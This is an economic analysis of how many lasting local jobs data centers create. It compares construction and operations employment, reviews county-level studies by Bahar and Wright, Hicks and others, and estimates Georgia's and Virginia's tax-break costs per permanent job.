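An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who started when ChatGPT came out would be finishing about now. The supply of electricians seems to be responding to demand. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reports that an electricians' union local in the Washington area has doubled its membership since 2018, to 14,700. Meta plans to spend $115 million on training tradespeople in 2026, and Google's charitable arm has pledged $50 million, according to 金融时报. Both companies need the workers, but the electricians they train can later work on other buildings, such as hospitals and factories.

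AI accounts for less of the construction labor shortage than contractors' forecasts can suggest. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors says that the American industry needs 349,000 new workers in 2026, but that figure covers every kind of building, and most of those workers would replace people who retire. About a fifth of electricians are over 55, so the industry would have to train many new workers even if the AI race ended.

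Training experienced frontier researchers is harder. American universities award about 4,000 PhDs a year in computer science and electrical engineering, and only some of those graduates work on AI. Researchers can learn the theory at a university, but few universities have the compute to run very large experiments. Most people can therefore get that experience only at a handful of companies, which then compete to keep them. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that giving universities access to public compute could matter as much as traditional research subsidies. That access would also let more safety researchers learn to run large experiments without joining an AI company.

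Labs can also make up for the shortage of researchers by having AI do more of the research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Those agents run on chips, so a lab that can't hire enough researchers has a reason to build more data centers, which would increase demand for electricians.

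## Whether data center jobs last after construction

Electricians who finish wiring a data center can move on to the next one, but the county keeps only the jobs that come with running it, and running it takes few people. Economists disagree about how many other local jobs a data center supports.

### Builders and permanent staff

Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, gives industry figures for employment during and after construction. A typical building takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 people working on it at the peak. Once open, a 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. Some distribution centers of that size would employ about 385.

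The ratio of 30 builders to one permanent worker exaggerates the difference in total work, because the permanent jobs continue for years. Suppose a data center has 50 permanent workers and takes 15 months to build, with a crew that peaks at 1,500 and averages half that. The builders do about 940 person-years of work, which the permanent workers would match in about 19 years. Data center companies typically plan for 15 to 20 years. A building that operates that long provides about as much work as its construction did, but employs far fewer people at a time.

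JLARC also commissioned a statewide model, which attributed 59,000 jobs a year to construction and 15,000 to operations. These totals include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their pay. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* explains that such models apply multipliers to direct spending and employment, so their totals can be much larger than a count of workers on site. Just over 8,000 people, including contractors, worked full time at Virginia's data centers in fiscal year 2023.

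Georgia's state auditor overstated the number of data center jobs created by a tax break by more than a factor of three. According to GPB's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026), the auditor credited the tax break with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs in 2025, then cut the figures to 8,505 and 1,641 without explaining the error. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), the underlying University of Georgia study, estimated that 70% of the construction would have happened without the tax break. The corrected figures are 30% of the original ones, so the auditor had apparently credited the tax break with every data center job in the state.

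Justice and Shepherd write that a data center almost always has fewer than 100 workers and usually fewer than 50. To qualify for Georgia's tax break, a data center must create only 25 jobs in a county of more than 50,000 people and five in a county of fewer than 30,000.

### Employment in 93 counties

Counting a data center's staff misses the jobs it brings to other local businesses. Bahar and Wright (2026) tried to measure these jobs in the May version of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*. They have since revised their results sharply downward, but the May version gives the most detail about construction.

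The researchers found opening dates for about 770 data centers, mostly by checking when each building first appeared on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. They then studied 93 counties that got their first large data center (more than 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024. They compared each county with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of counties without large data centers that had followed the same employment path before the opening. For example, suppose a county and its mix both have 100,000 jobs when the data center opens. If the mix has 110,000 six years later and the county has 114,600, the estimated effect is 4,600 jobs, or 4.2%.

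| Type of job | Simple comparison with other counties | Synthetic control, after six years | Extra jobs in the median county |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private jobs | 15% | 4.2% | 4,400 |
| Construction | 18% | 10.9% | 700 |
| Information | 41% | 22.4% | 500 |
| Professional services | 29% | 16.8% | Not given |

Companies tend to build data centers where employment is already growing, so the simple comparison is misleading. Jobs in the 93 counties had grown 13.6% between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8% elsewhere.

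The gain in information jobs, which include data processing and telecommunications, depended on who ran the data center. These jobs rose 43% in counties with only hyperscale operators, such as Amazon and Google, but did not rise in counties with only colocation operators, which lease space to other companies. Hyperscale operators often choose small counties, where a few jobs can be a large percentage increase, and the 43% came to only about 290 jobs. But a gap of 36 percentage points remained when Bahar and Wright compared counties of similar size. New information and construction businesses also opened around hyperscale sites but not around colocation sites. A likely reason is that hyperscale operators hire local companies to lay fiber and manage networks, while a colocation operator's tenants often keep their technical staff elsewhere.

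Average wages rose 2.8% in the May results. Pay rose for people who stayed in their jobs as well as for new hires, so the increase didn't come only from a few well-paid newcomers.

Bahar and Wright found no sign that job gains in counties with hyperscale sites came at the expense of total employment in neighboring counties. Employment in those neighboring counties rose slightly for three years and then returned to its expected level. Across whole commuting zones, the groups of counties within which people travel to work, total employment was up 1.7%.

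The estimated gain in construction employment across a commuting zone was 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The percentage gain in total employment was about 40% as large across the zone as in the host county, as one would expect when the zone includes other counties. If the construction gain had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have been about 4.4%. Bahar and Wright think it was smaller because construction is concentrated at the site, but the same result would appear if many of the builders had left other projects nearby.

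### Builders still at work in the sixth year

The 10.9% gain in construction jobs six years after a county's first data center opened is weak evidence that the work lasts, because many of the builders were probably working on new data centers. Of the 93 counties, 47 had more than one large data center, and many got another within two to four years. A campus can also take five years or more to complete, according to JLARC.

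Counties with only one large data center are a better test. Their construction employment was 13% higher, which suggests that some of the work continues without another large project. But this figure appears to be an average that includes the opening year, so the early years could account for much of it. With a different statistical method, the estimated construction gain for all the counties was 4.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

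The data end in 2024, so only counties whose first large data center opened by 2018 have data for a sixth year. Those data centers all opened before ChatGPT was released. The study also excludes established hubs such as Northern Virginia and Silicon Valley, where constant building is most likely to keep construction workers employed. The study is therefore weak evidence about how long the jobs created by the AI race will last.

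### From 4,400 jobs to between 100 and 200

A gain of 4,400 jobs in a median county is hard to explain when each data center employs 50 to 200 people. Bahar and Wright try to reconcile the figures using the median hyperscale county, which is much smaller. That county had 36,400 jobs and four large data centers, and gained about 1,640 jobs. If each data center employs 125 people, 500 of the new jobs are on site and each supports 2.3 others. That ratio is plausible, since earlier research found that each manufacturing job supports 1.6 others and each high-tech job supports 2.5.

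The explanation fails if the data centers employ fewer people or the job gain is larger. If each data center had 50 workers, as in Virginia, each on-site job would have to support seven others. The median county among all 93 has two large data centers. Even if each employed 200 people, the county's 4,400 extra jobs would require every on-site job to support ten others.

Some data centers employ more people. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, had over 1,300 builders at the peak of construction and has created more than 300 operations jobs, according to a magazine excerpt from Bahar and Wright. But two campuses of that size would still leave more than 3,700 of the 4,400 jobs unaccounted for.

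Two other results give reason to doubt the total. Employment rose 5.8% in counties with one large data center and 2.5% in counties with several, although one would expect more data centers to bring more jobs. Bahar and Wright also assigned invented opening dates to 300 counties that had no large data center. After six years, 63% of the resulting differences in employment were at least as large as the average in the real data center counties. This means one can't tell from a single county's job growth whether a data center caused it. It doesn't disprove the effect, because an average over 90 counties is more reliable than one county's result.

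The revised results, which Brookings published, cover about 1,500 data centers and compare them with 52 projects that developers had announced and then cancelled. This comparison is better because places that nearly got a data center usually had the power, land and fiber connections that developers look for. Over the first decade, data-processing jobs rose 56% in places that got a data center, and telecommunications jobs rose 43%. The telecommunications gain again appeared only around hyperscale sites. Wages did not change, and home prices rose 2% to 5%.

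In a typical county, these gains are 100 to 200 jobs. The revised results give no figure for total employment, so the closest figure in the May paper is the 500 extra information jobs. The comparison may make data centers look better than they are, because developers may have cancelled some projects where the local economy was weakening.

Most of the new jobs may be in the data centers themselves. In May 2026, Bahar and Wright attributed the growth in data-processing jobs to the operators' own staff (*What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*). If that is still right, the telecommunications jobs are the main evidence that other local businesses benefit.

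### Why other studies disagree

The economist Michael Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, found no net gain in jobs from data centers in Texas. He compared employment in the state's 254 counties before and after each opening, using data up to the end of 2024. Each opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential building, but he found no clear increase in total construction jobs. That pattern would be expected if crews moved from housing and utility projects.

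Hicks's evidence on total employment is weaker, because counties that got data centers were already growing at a different rate from the others. A second method, which followed employment for two years after each opening, also found no clear gain. Hicks treats effects he can't distinguish from chance as zero, but they may only be small. One of his estimates is 46 extra jobs in computing infrastructure per opening, close to the 50 workers JLARC reports for a Virginia data center.

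Yue and Zeng, whose Fortune article reported more building permits after a county's first data center, found larger gains in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. Employment in counties with data centers rose about 0.9% in the first three years and 3.5% in the longer term, compared with similar counties. The gains were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose 4.1% and wages 5.5%. Elsewhere the effect on jobs and wages was negligible, though unemployment fell slightly. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* explains that rural data centers often bring in specialized services from outside the county, so less of the money reaches local businesses.

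In the May results, by contrast, total employment rose more in small counties (5.6%) than in large ones (3.3%). The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Bahar and Wright divided counties by number of jobs, so their smaller half could include counties on the edge of a city. Those counties can hire contractors from the city, but a remote county may have none nearby.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, provide more direct evidence on how long jobs last. To remove the effect of developers choosing prosperous places, they predicted each county's data center growth from the industry's growth abroad, the county's distance from major fiber lines and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. Data centers' effect on construction jobs was almost 90% smaller over the period to 2020 than over the period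 to 2005. Their effect on data-processing jobs was undetectable at first, but by 2020 the same increase in data center revenue had raised those jobs by about 29%.

A county with many college students or graduates in 1980 might have prospered without data centers. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the gains in construction and total employment were no longer clear, but the gain in data processing remained. In a later version, they replaced the college measure with terrain and access to fiber lines. They still found that construction gains were stronger at first and gains in total employment lasted.

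| Study | Compared with | Total employment | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | Counties with the same earlier growth | Up 4–5% | Construction up 11% in the sixth year |
| Brookings, revised results | Places with cancelled projects | No figure | 100–200 jobs in a typical county |
| Hicks | Other Texas counties | No clear effect | 195 non-residential building jobs per opening |
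| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centers | Up 3.5% | Little gain in rural counties |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties less exposed to the industry's growth | Up, but unclear within states | Construction gains fade, data-processing gains last |

Part of the disagreement is about effects too small to measure. In a county with 100,000 jobs, 150 more would raise employment by only 0.15%, and ordinary changes in the economy would hide that. The null result for Texas and the revised estimate of 100 to 200 jobs can therefore both be right.

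The choice of comparison explains much of the remaining difference between the estimates. In Bahar and Wright's data, a simple comparison gave a total gain of 15%, and matching counties by their earlier growth reduced it to 4% or 5%. Using cancelled projects as the comparison gave a much smaller estimate for the jobs most closely tied to data centers. Yue and Zeng's 3.5% might also shrink with that comparison. Their estimate includes the effects of any data centers that follow a county's first, while Hicks measures the effect of each opening.

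### What a lasting job costs the public

A subsidy's cost per job depends on which jobs are counted. The corrected summary of the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) puts the cost at $42,646 per job in fiscal year 2025, but most of those jobs were in construction. Dividing the whole net cost of about $433 million by the 1,641 operations jobs alone gives about $264,000 per job.

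The summary describes a representative complex near Atlanta with three buildings, together worth more than $2 billion. Local governments waive $5.9 million of its $33.6 million property tax. At 50 workers per building, the complex has 150 lasting jobs, so the waiver costs about $39,000 per job. If the waiver is the same every year, it costs that much per job each year.

The state also gives up sales tax on the computers. In Virginia, equipment accounts for 68% of data center investment. If the share is the same in Atlanta, the complex there would hold about $1.36 billion of equipment, and Georgia's 4% state sales tax on it would be about $54 million. Operators typically replace computers every five years, so this is about $11 million a year, or $73,000 per job. Together, the two tax breaks cost about $112,000 a year for each lasting job, more than the roughly $100,000 a data center worker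 in Virginia earns.

Even this figure is too low if the complex would have opened without the tax breaks. Justice and Shepherd estimate that the state exemption is decisive for only 30% of such projects. If the same share applies to these tax breaks, each additional lasting job costs about $370,000 a year.

The county may still gain revenue overall, because it collects the other $27.8 million in property tax. If it offers the same waiver to ten such projects and three of them come only because of it, those three bring in $83 million a year, while the county gives up $41 million on the seven that would have come anyway. The state fares much worse, having given up $474 million in fiscal year 2025 and recovered about $42 million through taxes on the extra activity. So a county can have a good financial reason to want a data center that provides few jobs, while state taxpayers bear most of the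 cost.

American states offer these subsidies partly because they compete with each other. Justice and Shepherd describe how North Carolina and Virginia both wanted an Apple data center in 2009. When Apple seemed to favor Virginia, North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades and won the project. Virginia then adopted its own exemption to attract later projects. Between 2012 and 2016, a third of states made it easier for data centers to qualify for incentives.

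State incentives for data centers often go where they have the least effect. According to Brookings, they equal about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale counties, too little to influence most decisions about where to build. In colocation counties they equal 62% and may well determine where companies build, but those data centers bring the fewest additional jobs. George Mason University (2026) reports that Virginia kept its sales tax exemption but began recovering some of the money in July 2026 by taxing data centers' electricity, up to $600 million a year. The exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025.

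### Earlier booms and the conditions for lasting jobs

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal program that began building dams and power plants across a poor part of the South in the 1930s, is an encouraging precedent. Bahar and Wright cite a study by the economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti, which found large and persistent gains in manufacturing employment. But gains in farm employment faded after the federal subsidies ended. Factories could keep using the electricity and roads the program had provided, and nearby factories gave one another customers and a shared pool of trained workers.

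Unlike the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplied electricity to employers, a data center competes with them for it. Yue and Zeng found that local electricity prices rose about 5% after a data center began operating, which could drive away factories that employ more people. The local effect could be better where the operator pays for new power lines and power plants that others can use.

Coal and shale booms are a closer match to data centers because much of the work depends on continued investment. Appalachian counties gained mining jobs when energy prices rose in the 1970s and lost many of them when prices fell in the 1980s. A shale well needs a large crew during drilling but few workers afterward, so jobs disappear when companies stop drilling new wells. A study cited by Bahar and Wright found higher employment and incomes in shale counties, but also higher housing costs.

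Data center construction jobs depend on a steady supply of new projects. Suppose a region has 20 data centers with 50 permanent workers each and is building four more, with an average of 750 builders each. It has 1,000 permanent workers and 3,000 builders. If developers cut back to building two at a time, the region loses 1,500 construction jobs, even though its number of data centers is still growing. It would need 30 more data centers to replace those jobs with permanent ones. JLARC similarly concludes that Virginia's industry must keep growing to maintain its current economic benefits.

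Even without new buildings, data centers provide some steady work for local electricians and cooling technicians, because electrical and cooling parts wear out and new computers may need more power than the old ones. The computers cost much more than these parts, but Virginia has no major manufacturer of them, so most of the money spent on replacing computers creates jobs elsewhere.

A region keeps more of the benefit if local companies can do the specialized work. In *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) say that the usual quick and secretive deals bring little lasting benefit. They argue that competition for large sites and power connections now gives regions leverage to ask for other investments. Because delays are so costly, a company might agree to train local workers or hire local suppliers in return for quick approval.

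Workers who learn a trade building data centers can keep their careers even if the county loses the jobs. In Northern Virginia, one electricians' apprenticeship program has grown from 300 to 500 people per training course because of data centers. A county with no other large projects will probably lose its skilled workers once construction ends.

How long the jobs last also depends on the AI race. If competition only brings construction forward, it adds little work overall but makes the eventual drop in jobs steeper. For example, one crew of up to 1,500 could complete three buildings in about four years. If three crews worked at the same time, they might all be looking for work after 15 months. A slowdown in AI research would reduce construction jobs first, because operators would still need people to run the data centers that serve customers.

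Remote data centers built to train AI models would be more exposed to a limit on capability research. Such a limit could leave them with little to do, while a data center near a city could keep serving customers. JLARC suggests that economically distressed areas far from customers might be able to attract this kind of remote data center. Rural counties also seem to gain the fewest other jobs from a data center, so they have good reason to negotiate for tax revenue during construction instead of relying on promises of permanent jobs.
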